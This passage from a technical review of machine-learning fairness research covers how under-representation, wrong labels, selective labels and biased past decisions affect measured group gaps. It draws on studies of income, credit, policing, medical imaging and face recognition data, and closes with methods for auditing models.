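| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skin tumours, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Deleting 80% of the group changed no gap by more than 0.03. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in two cases, between men and women in the income data and on the chest X-rays, and narrowed it significantly between married and unmarried people. In the credit and crime data, the gap varied so much from run to run (by 0.13 and 0.11) that a modest effect could have been missed.

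The effects were probably small because the models could apply what they learned from one group to the other. The models did not have the person's group as an input, so they had to use one rule for everybody. If age and past arrests relate to reoffending in much the same way for Black and white defendants, a model can learn this relation from white defendants alone.

Wrong labels had a much larger effect. In the income data, changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women from positive to negative raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman did. With a fifth of the positives mislabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Adding more records with faulty labels may therefore make a model worse for the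 group they describe.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation in training data. They advise developers who have only a few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group to save those records for testing the model. They also urge readers not to use the results as an excuse to neglect such groups when collecting data.

### When more data widens the gap

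In experiments by Zhioua and colleagues, more data sometimes increased the gap. They altered the income dataset so that 90% of the men and 10% of the women had the positive outcome, trained models on samples of increasing size, and tested them on a large dataset. The smallest samples produced the smallest gaps on nearly every measure. A small sample could understate the gap by as much as 0.38. When they gave men and women the same rate of positive outcomes, this effect almost disappeared.

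They found the explanation by measuring how much the models relied on each person's sex, which was one of the inputs. Models trained on small samples made little use of it. As the samples grew, the models learned that women in these data rarely had the positive outcome and began to predict it less often for women.

The same thing would happen with the earlier medical test for a disease that is rarer in group B. A model trained almost entirely on group A treats the two groups alike. With enough records from B, the model learns how rare the disease is in that group and stops flagging its members. This reduces errors but creates a gap in true positive rates between the groups.

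Zhioua and colleagues then kept the total at 1,000 records and varied the share of each sex. A very small share for one sex made the gap look smaller in data with a large difference in base rates, but larger in data with no such difference. A developer with few women in the dataset therefore can't assume that the measured gap exaggerates the true one.

They also simulated a developer collecting more data. Starting with 100 men and 2 women from a Dutch census, they added randomly chosen women until there were 100 of each. The gap grew on every measure except AUC. The gap shrank when they added only women with the positive outcome.

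Adding only positives is deliberate outcome-dependent sampling. Like the extra weight for ill people in the hospital example, it corrects the data only if positives were missing, and we cannot tell from the smaller gap whether they were.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Medical images allow a more direct comparison because researchers can choose the exact makeup of each training set. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used a public archive of skin lesions to build seven training sets, ranging from only men to only women. The sets had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and a balanced mix of ages. They tested every model on equal numbers of men and women.

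The sex gap depended largely on the proportion of men and women in the training data. Models trained only or mostly on men did better on men. When the data had equal numbers of each, or a majority of women, an ordinary model did about equally well on both sexes. It did better on women only when the data contained no men, and even then the advantage was smaller than the one men had when the data contained no women.

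To study age, Raumanns and colleagues built three training sets with equal numbers of men and women. One favoured younger patients, one favoured older patients, and one had equal numbers from five age bands. With all three sets, the models were best at telling malignant from benign lesions in patients aged 50 or under, and generally did worse as patients got older. In the set that favoured older patients, only 5% of the images came from the youngest band and 35% from people over 80, yet the models still did best on the youngest patients. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that would be a difference in noise.

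These results are tentative because Raumanns and colleagues repeated each set-up with only five random splits and ran no significance tests. The training sets differed in size as well as in age, with 2,348 images in the one that favoured older patients and 4,740 in the one that favoured younger patients. When the researchers tested the models on two other collections of skin images, accuracy fell and the pattern of gaps changed.

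The sex gap may also depend on the amount of data. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with those of Sies and colleagues (2022), who tested a commercial skin-cancer program and found no significant difference between the sexes, even though its more than 150,000 training images were mostly of men. We would expect this if the gap in the smaller archive came from variance, because even a minority share of 150,000 images can include enough women.

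Researchers have proposed that chest X-ray models perform differently on women and men because breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in the image. Weng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cropping the breasts out of the X-rays, and the gaps remained. The relative performance on women and men also differed between two large public datasets, which suggests that the cause lies in the datasets rather than in anatomy. But the number of women did not fully explain the gaps either. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites the study among cases in which a model's performance on images of women stayed the same or fell as the share of women in training rose.

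### Faces

The older research on face recognition began with the same expectation. Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru studied software that guesses a person's gender. Face recognition has long been less accurate for women, and many people assumed that the training data contained too few of them.

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 models, using two large collections of photographs, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. When the training data contained equal numbers of men and women, accuracy was still higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. Training on women alone gave the best results for women in only 6 of 24 comparisons, whereas training on men alone gave the best results for men in 20.

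The most accurate combination of photographs and method had its smallest gap when 75% of the training data showed women. The table gives the results on police photographs of white people. Accuracy is the share of matching pairs that the program accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Share of women in training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
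| None | 99.50% | 94.94% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% |

Between the second row and the third, the gap falls from 1.79 points to 1.02. Women gain 0.12 points and men lose 0.65, so most of the narrowing comes from the men's loss. An auditor who looked only at the gap would see it shrink as the mix changed and might conclude that the shortage of women had caused it.

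A better explanation came from the test photographs. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) noticed that men's and women's hair affects face recognition differently. Their software found facial hair in 70% of the police photographs of white men and 90% of those of Black men. Two men look less alike if only one of them has a beard, which helps the program tell them apart. Women's hair tends to cover more of the face.

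Bhatta and colleagues removed the photographs of bald and bearded men and balanced the rest by how much of the image hair covered. Most of the gap disappeared, both for a standard program and for one trained on equal numbers of women and men.

If men and women in the target population wear their hair this way, the difference is structural in the sense used here, although its origin is social. Adding more photographs of women with the same hairstyles would not remove it. The levelling-off in Albiero and colleagues' experiments was therefore genuine, but it did not show that women's faces are harder to recognise. Finding the cause required comparing similar photographs.

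### Why some groups benefit and others do not

Some researchers have since turned to predicting which groups will benefit from more data. In December 2025, Alloula and colleagues proposed the *latent separation hypothesis*, that the benefit depends on a neural network's latent (internal) representations, the numerical summaries it makes of each image or text. If the network represents ill women much as it represents ill men, and healthy women much as healthy men, then what it learns from men will also work for women. If the representations differ, the network needs examples from both.

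The simplest test trains a network to classify handwritten digits, some red and some green, as odd or even. Colour makes no difference to this task, so a network trained mostly on red digits does equally well on green ones. But a network trained only on digits below five does badly on the higher digits, because its training data included none of them. Dividing the digits by colour or by value creates groups of equal size with equal shares of odd and even digits, so neither group size nor base rates can explain why only the division by value affects accuracy.

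They then trained models on chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. For each way of dividing the data into two groups, they created eleven training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In the X-ray data, the share of older patients made no difference to accuracy on older patients. In the skin data, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set contained none from that source.

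Three common explanations failed to predict these differences. Groups did not reliably benefit from a larger share of the data when they had been rare in the network's earlier training, when the network had previously done badly on them, or when they had an uneven balance of positives and negatives. The distance between the two groups' representations was a much better predictor. In the tests that retrained the whole network, the correlation between this distance and sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

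To measure the distance, they compare people who have the same outcome but belong to different groups. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of falling into any one region of the representation. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If the distance is at most ε, and two models differ only in how they use the same representation, Alloula and colleagues derive the limit

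change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

A model can treat two groups differently only as far as their representations differ. So, among people with the same outcome, each model's accuracy on the group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone. Between two models, the group's accuracy can therefore differ by at most 2ε more than overall accuracy does. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by one point, the group's accuracy can differ by at most five points.

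The limit also requires that either the groups have the same base rate or "accuracy" gives positives and negatives equal weight. Suppose the features carry no information about the label, and 90% of one group but 10% of the other are positive. A model trained on the first group marks everyone positive, and a model trained on the second marks everyone negative. If the groups are the same size, each model is correct for half of all people. But switching from the first model to the second lowers accuracy on the first group from 90% to 10%, even though the representations are identical. With equal weighting, both models score 50% on each group. Alloula and colleagues used this equally weighted measure in their experiments.

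This condition helps explain why the results conflict. Zhioua and colleagues saw large effects from the mix where base rates differed greatly and the models were given each person's sex. Alloula and colleagues instead measured whether a model needs examples from the group to recognise the outcome in that group.

A related property is *subgroup separability*, or how easily a model can predict a person's group from the other features, which Ceccon and colleagues measured with AUC. The AUC was 0.998 for sex on the chest X-rays and 0.93 for sex in the income data, the two cases where deleting the group widened the gap. It was below 0.7 for race in the employment and reoffending data, where deletion made no difference. But it was also above 0.98 for marital status and for ethnicity in the crime data, and there the gap did not widen. A model may be able to recognise a group without needing a different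 rule for it. Separability better predicted the harm from wrong labels, since a model that can recognise a group can learn the errors in that group's labels and repeat them.

The hypothesis has practical appeal for developers because they can measure the distance before collecting more data. Alloula and colleagues correctly predicted that balancing the data by sex or race would do little for two large models that read X-rays. Balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy by two to three points.

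The evidence that separation between the groups causes the sensitivity is still weak. Training a network to keep the groups closer together reduced the distance by about 13% and the effect of the mix from 0.01 to 0.00, but the effect was already tiny. The experiments also kept the size of each training set fixed, so every record added from one group replaced a record from the other, whereas a hospital that recruits more women usually keeps its records of men.

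### What a shrinking or a level curve leaves open

Adding data can close a gap even when the groups really differ. If a disease looks different in women, a model trained on men will miss it in them, but it can learn the difference from more records of women. In that case, the shortage of records and the real difference together cause the gap. According to Alloula and colleagues, extra data helps most where the groups differ most in how the outcome appears. Closing the gap may be all a developer needs, but it does not rule out a difference in the population.

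A gap that levels off as records are added is no easier to interpret. In the hospital example, collecting more records from B in the usual way would leave the 30-point gap in positive predictive value in place, whether the disease is rarer in B (World 1) or the hospital misses many of B's ill members (World 2). An auditor who takes the leveling off as a sign of a real difference will therefore be wrong in World 2.

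The learning-curve method assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the old ones. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and leave the origin of the data outside their study. The age gap in skin lesions shows why the assumption matters. Older skin may really be harder to read, but doctors may also photograph only the more puzzling lesions of older patients, who tend to have many harmless spots. More images from the same clinics would leave the gap in place in either case.

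Deleting records at random has a similar limit, because it imitates only uniform under-sampling. Ceccon and colleagues found that randomly deleting most of a group from several common datasets had little effect on the gap. Their results do not show what would happen if the missing people were mainly those with the positive outcome, or those who live far from a hospital. The test data were "unbiased" only in that they were drawn at random from the original dataset, so they kept any faults it had. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from an accurate one that contains real group differences.

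The reoffending data that Ceccon and colleagues used probably include too many reoffenders, an error Barenstein found in ProPublica's original dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate to 36.2%. Ceccon and colleagues list rates of 39% for white defendants and 52% for Black defendants, which suggests that they used the uncorrected version. Deleting Black defendants at random changed the gap by only 0.01, and no amount of random deletion would have exposed the extra reoffenders, because they were in both the training and test data.

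## How past decisions about whom to observe distort group comparisons

With selective labels, the people whose outcomes are known are rarely a random sample. Officers search people who look suspicious, banks lend to applicants they expect to repay, judges release defendants who seem safe, and doctors order tests for patients with worrying symptoms. If the decision-makers treated one group more harshly, that group may look worse in the data, but it may also look better than it is.

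### Opposite gaps from the same searches

Suppose police stop 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, half of the people have a 10% chance of carrying a weapon and half have a 30% chance. Officers can tell the two halves apart by how people behave, but they don't record that behavior. They search everyone in B but only the high-risk half of A.

An analyst who receives the records can leave out the people whom officers did not search, or count them as unarmed.

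| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People searched | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weapons found | 150 | 200 |
| Rate among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Rate if everyone else counts as unarmed | 15% | 20% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |

Groups A and B carry weapons at the same rate. If the analyst leaves out the unsearched people, A looks riskier than B, because the searched members of A all come from its high-risk half. If the analyst counts the unsearched people as unarmed, B looks riskier, because about 50 members of A were carrying weapons that nobody found.

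Both practices are common. When lenders train a model only on people who received loans, they call it the "known good-bad" approach. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the approach can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. In medicine, developers often count patients without a test result as healthy.

The distortion would be easier to handle if the officers had recorded the behaviour that guided them. The analyst could then compare high-risk people in A with high-risk people in B and find a rate of 30% in both groups. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) classes such outcomes as missing at random.

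### Bias reversal

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, though many people assume it will inherit it. In the paper's model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses c for each search, and gains an extra τ from searching a Black person. The officer therefore searches white people whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c, and Black people whose chance is at least c − τ. In the example above, c could be 25% and τ could be 15 percentage points, which gives search thresholds of 25% for A and 10% for B.

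Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ, the officers' bias against Black people, grows, the model's predicted risk for Black people falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white people do not change. More biased officers search Black people at a lower threshold of risk. This adds people with a lower risk than anyone the officers were already searching, so the average risk among those searched falls. Once τ reaches c, officers search every Black person and the hit rate equals the true rate. A model trained on the searches therefore recommends fewer searches of Black people if the officers were more biased against them. They call this *bias reversal*.

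The result has three main conditions:

- The outcome is known only for the people whom the decision-maker selected, and the model learns only from them.
- The decision-maker ranks people by risk within each group but applies a different bar to one group.
- The decision-maker uses information about risk that the dataset lacks.

Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which would be false if officers planted evidence or ignored it. They allow for officers misjudging people, as long as the errors are random and meet a mild technical condition.

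The model must also have data on each person's race or be able to infer it. Otherwise, the effect may fall on the wrong group. Suppose a model's only input is which of two districts a person comes from, one mostly white and the other mostly Black. If the biased officers carry out their additional searches on Black people in the mostly white district, the lower hit rate there will mainly reduce the predicted risk of white people.

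Bias reversal disappears if developers count unsearched people as unarmed or train the model to predict whether an officer would search someone. Under either method, the predicted risk for Black people rises as officers become more biased against them. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring software is often trained to imitate past human decisions.

In hiring and lending, biased decisions leave fewer recorded outcomes for the disadvantaged group, but a model trained on those outcomes can still err in the group's favour. A manager biased against Black applicants hires them only if they seem exceptionally good. Those hired then perform better than their recorded qualifications would suggest, so a model trained on employees' performance overrates Black applicants. A college that lowers its bar to help a group may lead a model trained on its students' results to underrate that group.

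Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police made more than 4 million pedestrian stops and over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, so that every outcome was known. With half of these records, they built a risk model that included the officers' stated reasons for each stop. They used it to simulate which people in the other half an officer would have searched, with different risk thresholds for Black and white people. They then trained new models without the officers' reasons, to represent information missing from a dataset.

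The hypothetical officers always searched half of the people, and Black people made up between 80% and 95% of those searched. As the bias against Black people grew, a model trained only on searched people ranked fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, ranked more Black people in the top half.

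The simulation is an imperfect test of the theorem because the number of searches was fixed. Searching more Black people therefore meant searching fewer white people, and only the riskiest ones. Part of the reversal must come from the resulting higher predictions for white people, which do not change in the theorem.

The theorem compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it does not guarantee that the mistreated group will look safer than the other. Suppose the true rate in B is still 20%, but of 1,000 people, 700 have a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, 100 have a 20% chance and 200 have a 55% chance. With the same bar of 25% as for A, officers would search 200 members of B and find weapons on 55% of them. With a biased bar of 15%, they would search 300 and find weapons on 43%. The bias lowers B's apparent risk, as the theorem predicts, but B still looks riskier than A, where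 the hit rate is 30%.

A model trained on data from biased decisions can disadvantage the group those decisions were biased against. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of judges to correct for missing outcomes in New York City bail cases. They found that an algorithm trained without data on race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct.

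### Patients without a test result

Medical datasets often record untested patients as not having a disease, and this coding prevents bias reversal. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that many models define by laboratory results. If 20% of each group has sepsis, but doctors test everyone in A and only the high-risk half of B, B will look healthier because fewer of its members were tested. When that half contains three-quarters of B's cases, the recorded rates are 20% for A and 15% for B. A model trained on these records may advise against testing members of B, which would leave even more of their illness unrecorded.

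Chang and colleagues call any difference in testing rates between groups *disparate censorship*, and a difference between groups among patients with the same risk *undertesting*. The distinction matters because a healthier group should need fewer tests. They ask when undertesting makes a model worse at ranking patients within one group, or at ranking ill patients of one group above healthy patients of the other.

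If the groups have the same features and the same risk given those features, undertesting creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients in each group, provided the model does not use group membership, because it then has no way to treat the groups differently. If the features differ, a gap can appear when doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss ill patients. In simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group produced only a small gap in AUC, at most 0.01. If the features relate to the disease differently in each group, a gap can appear unless, within each group, doctors miss high-risk patients less often than low-risk ones.

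These results assume that the features fully determine who is ill and that the tests make no errors. They also concern only ranking, and a model can rank patients correctly while underestimating the risk of all of them.

Chang and colleagues looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive most of the common tests examined, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for patients' risk, so it does not prove undertesting.

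*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) also found in its experiments that inaccurate labels harmed the disadvantaged group when they further raised its recorded fraud rate, but made the model fairer when they lowered that rate.

### Residual unfairness

Developers who try to remove these distortions by making the model satisfy a fairness criterion can check that criterion only on people whose outcomes they know. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a lender checks equal opportunity only among people it approved. The true positive rate is then 100% in every group, so the gap between groups is always zero.

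*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies a new model that satisfies equal opportunity among past borrowers but not among all applicants. It calls the remaining gap *residual unfairness*. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan, with the same distribution of credit scores. In the past, the bank lent to all 1,000 in A but was stricter with B.

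| Credit score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Past borrowers among them, A | Past borrowers among them, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Medium | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Low | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

A developer wants the new model to approve 80% of creditworthy people in each group. Using data on past borrowers, the developer meets this target by approving people with high and medium scores in A (800 of 1,000 creditworthy borrowers) but only people with high scores in B (400 of 500). The audit finds that the model approves 80% of creditworthy borrowers in both groups, but among all creditworthy applicants, it approves 80% in A and only 40% in B.

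The adjustment caused this gap. Approving everyone with a high or medium score would have accepted 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group. But among past borrowers, the true positive rates would have been 80% for A and 100% for B, so an auditor would have concluded that the model favoured B.

Let Δ be a group's true positive rate in the population minus its true positive rate in the data. If the rates in the data are equal, Kallus and Zhou show that

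gap in the population = Δ for A − Δ for B.

Here Δ is zero for A and −40 points for B, so the gap is 40 points. Kallus and Zhou call this condition *disparate benefit of the doubt*. The bank approved creditworthy people with mediocre scores if they belonged to A, but rejected most of those who belonged to B. As a result, creditworthy borrowers from B have higher scores than creditworthy applicants from B in general. Even if selection raises the scores in both groups, the adjusted model still disadvantages B if selection affects B's true positive rate more than A's throughout the range of cut-offs in use. In a simulated loan market, the adjusted model disadvantaged B whenever the developer equalised the true positive rates at a level from 58% to 95%.

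If the bank had instead lent to a random half of B, there would be no residual unfairness, because uniform under-sampling leaves true positive rates unchanged.

They interpret the scores as everyone's true chances of repayment, which assumes that selection depended only on recorded features. Rambachan and Roth assume that it also depended on unrecorded ones, which is why the two papers' conclusions about a biased lender can differ so much. If the lender relied on impressions it did not record, a model trained on its borrowers may overestimate B's chances of repayment. If it relied on recorded scores, the predictions may be correct, but a fairness adjustment can set the cut-off for B too high.

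Kallus and Zhou also used the stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict which people suspected of carrying a weapon were innocent, and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate the effect on the whole city, they reweighted the records to match the racial make-up of each police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for the remaining groups and 20% for white Hispanic people. When they required equalised odds, the estimates ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

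These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resemble other residents in all other features. This is doubtful, because the features include officers' reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", and most residents have given the police no such reason. The figures therefore show how differences in where police stop people can undo a fairness adjustment, but they are weak evidence of how many New Yorkers the model would wrongly target.

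### Unequal surveillance

Past decisions also affect how much information a system has about each person. Someone who lives in a heavily watched area appears in more records and has more chances to match a suspicious pattern by accident.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates the effect for a system that checks 100 indicators, such as presence at a location linked to a crime, and flags anyone who matches at least three. An innocent resident of neighbourhood A has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and an innocent resident of the more heavily watched neighbourhood B has a 2% chance. The expected number of accidental matches, λ, is then 0.5 in A and 2 in B. The chance of at least three matches is approximately

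1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2),

which is 1.4% in A and 32% in B. If each neighbourhood has 100,000 innocent residents, the system flags about 1,400 people in A and 32,300 in B. Four times the exposure produces roughly 23 times as many false alerts.

The difference grows because a false alert requires several coincidences. If each is four times as likely in B as in A, three particular coincidences are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely to occur together. The actual ratio is lower because matches in B are no longer rare. A stricter rule reduces false alerts but increases the disparity. If the system required five matches, it would flag about 0.02% of A and 5% of B, a ratio of about 300.

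Pollanen assumes that matches are rare and independent of each other, that everyone in a neighbourhood has the same exposure, and that everybody faces the same threshold. He does not test the predictions on data from a working surveillance system. He argues that adjusting the threshold cannot remove the disparity. That is true of a common threshold, but a higher threshold for group B could bring the false-alert rates closer together. He objects that this would only build the unequal exposure into the rules.

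He illustrates the effect with census records of 30,162 people and 15 invented "flags", such as being married or having a high income. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 flags on average, and Black women matched 1.49. With a threshold of three flags, the men were 4.1 times as likely to trigger an alert. With a threshold of seven, they were 107 times as likely, though this figure is fragile because the reported rates imply that only one of the 1,399 Black women reached seven. These gaps came from differences in recorded incomes, jobs and family circumstances, even though the groups were watched equally. A real group difference can therefore produce the same disproportionate gap in alerts as unequal surveillance.

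### What an auditor must know about the decision-maker

Knowing that past decisions were biased against a group is not enough to work out how they distort a group comparison. In every row of the next table, the decision-makers treat B more harshly than A. The groups are again identical. Half of each group has a 10% risk and the other half has a 30% risk, so the true rate is always 20%.

| Decision and outcome | People with a known outcome | Rates if the others are left out | Rates if the others get an assumed outcome |
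|---|---|---|---|
| Police search: carrying a weapon | All of B, high-risk half of A | A 30%, B 20% | Unarmed: A 15%, B 20% |
| Medical test: illness | All of A, high-risk half of B | A 20%, B 30% | Healthy: A 20%, B 15% |
| Bail: misconduct after release | All of A, low-risk half of B | A 20%, B 10% | No misconduct: A 20%, B 5% |
| Loan: default | All of A, low-risk half of B | A 20%, B 10% | Default: A 20%, B 55% |

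To predict the direction of the error, an auditor has to know whether the decision selects high-risk or low-risk people, which group faced the stricter standard, and how the developers handled missing outcomes. The auditor also has to know what information guided the decision and whether the dataset contains it.

A small change in the selection rule can reverse which group a fairness adjustment disadvantages. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit card holders and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes. Adjusting a model for fairness on the remaining records disadvantaged younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, the adjustment disadvantaged older people.

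An auditor can sometimes infer which group faced the stricter standard, but hit rates alone are unreliable because of infra-marginality. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), hit rates for white and Black drivers were generally comparable across nine American states, so the outcome test suggested no bias against Black drivers. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* uses both the hit rate and the search rate. If officers search one group more often and find contraband on its members less often, the test indicates that they searched that group on weaker evidence. In the original search example, the test correctly identifies group B, because officers searched its members twice as often and had a lower hit rate.

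The paper applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The results suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and the results for nearly all the other agencies were inconclusive. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

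The test's guarantee holds only if the share of people who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk increases. The paper finds that this condition holds approximately in data on lending, law school, reoffending and police stops. But the researchers had to estimate risk from incomplete records, and they knew loan outcomes only for people who had received loans.

The assumption fails in the example where 200 members of B had a 55% risk. Officers required less evidence to search B than A, but they searched 30% of B, with a hit rate of 43%, and 50% of A, with a hit rate of 30%. The test would wrongly indicate that they had searched A on weaker evidence.

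Even a correct result shows only which group faced the lower bar for being searched, not how many people in each group carry weapons. In the original example, based on the searches alone, the true rate in A could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, depending on how many of the 500 unsearched people were armed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how such missing outcomes limit what researchers can learn about a model's accuracy and fairness.

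## What an auditor can detect from the data or the model

Auditors usually test a model on records held out from its training data, so the test records share that data's faults. The audit may then miss a fault in the model or report one that does not exist. *Machine learning for medical imaging* recommends test data that match the target population instead.

### The chest X-ray dispute

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays totalling 707,626 images. The models predicted whether an image had the label "no finding", meaning no disease. A group's underdiagnosis rate was the share of its ill patients whom the model marked "no finding". In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, patients under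 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

These groups also had fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which the model marks a healthy patient as ill. The researchers took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would have raised both error rates.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. In one of the collections, 7% of white women over 40, 15% of white women under 40 and 21% of Black women under 40 had the "no finding" label. A model that can infer age from an image will assign younger patients a higher probability of "no finding". With a single threshold for everyone, it will give that label to a larger share of younger patients, both healthy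 and ill, even if every label in the data is correct.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose group B has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors mistakenly record its 40 mild cases as healthy. They diagnose everyone in group A correctly. One model recognises each patient's group from the image and copies the doctors' mistakes, while another identifies every ill patient. The table shows the results for group B, where "positive" means ill.

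| | Model that copies the mistakes | Model that finds every ill patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| True positive rate in the audit | 100% (60 of 60) | 100% (60 of 60) |
| False positive rate in the audit | 0% (0 of 140) | 29% (40 of 140) |

Neither model makes any errors in group A. The audit therefore finds no gap for the model that misses 40 ill people, and a 29-point gap for the model that misses nobody.

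Bernhardt and colleagues point out a contradiction in blaming the model for such a gap. The auditor has to assume the test labels are correct. But the training labels come from the same collection, so they would be correct too, and the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them. The labels came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports. When other researchers compared some of these labels with radiologists' own annotations, the software scored only 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 is perfect.

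Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their labels were not unbiased and that the disparities probably came from the data. They described their result as "bias amplification", in which a model adds to the bias in its labels, but measuring the added bias requires correct labels for comparison. A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), concerned other differences between the groups that might explain the gaps. A published reply responded to both critiques.

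The dispute matters because the two causes need different remedies. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers who know what the population should look like can correct for differences in age or disease rates by rebalancing the data or adjusting thresholds, but wrong labels require experts to annotate the images again. Later research still measures underdiagnosis by false positive rates for "no finding". *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Since disease is much rarer in the young, an auditor cannot determine the cause from the size of that gap alone.

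### Testing a model from outside

Companies often sell access to a model without disclosing its training data. Juarez and colleagues designed a test for an outside auditor who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The test is meant to detect whether a group made up a smaller share of the training data than of a reference distribution that the auditor chooses. It relies on *overfitting*, a model's tendency to be more accurate on people who closely resemble its training examples.

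The auditor proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a *shadow model* on data from the reference distribution, using the same learning algorithm as the audited model.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two models apart by their accuracy on batches of test cases.
3. Compare how well this classifier works on each group.
4. Repeat the experiment with a second home-made model in place of the audited one, to learn how large a difference arises by chance.

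A model trained mostly on men tends to do better than the shadow model on men and worse on women, because its training data included more men and fewer women. The two effects almost cancel out when averaged over everyone, but the comparison between groups in the third step reveals them.

Juarez and colleagues tried the test on models that predict income and models that set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The reference data had equal numbers of men and women for income, and equal numbers of white and Asian patients for warfarin. The table shows how often the test detected an uneven mix at a threshold that allowed false alarms for 10% of properly trained models. For comparison, it includes a simpler test that raises an alarm when the model is much less accurate on the smaller group.

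| Men or white patients in the training data | Income, full test | Income, simple test | Warfarin, full test | Warfarin, simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 82% | 63% |
| 80% | 41% | 0% | 38% | 17% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The full test works well only when one group is nearly absent from the training data. When one group makes up 60% of the data, the test flags the model hardly more often than it would flag a properly trained one. The simple test fails on income because even models trained on 90% men were more accurate for women (79.8%) than for men (78.5%). In one experiment with faces, however, the simple test caught 99% of the models trained only on white people, while the full test caught 64%.

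The share of alarms that are wrong can also be higher than the 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 100 commercial models had training data with a 90/10 mix and the other 90 had balanced data. The income test would catch 8 of the 10 and raise 9 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right. Juarez and colleagues did not estimate how common uneven training data are in practice.

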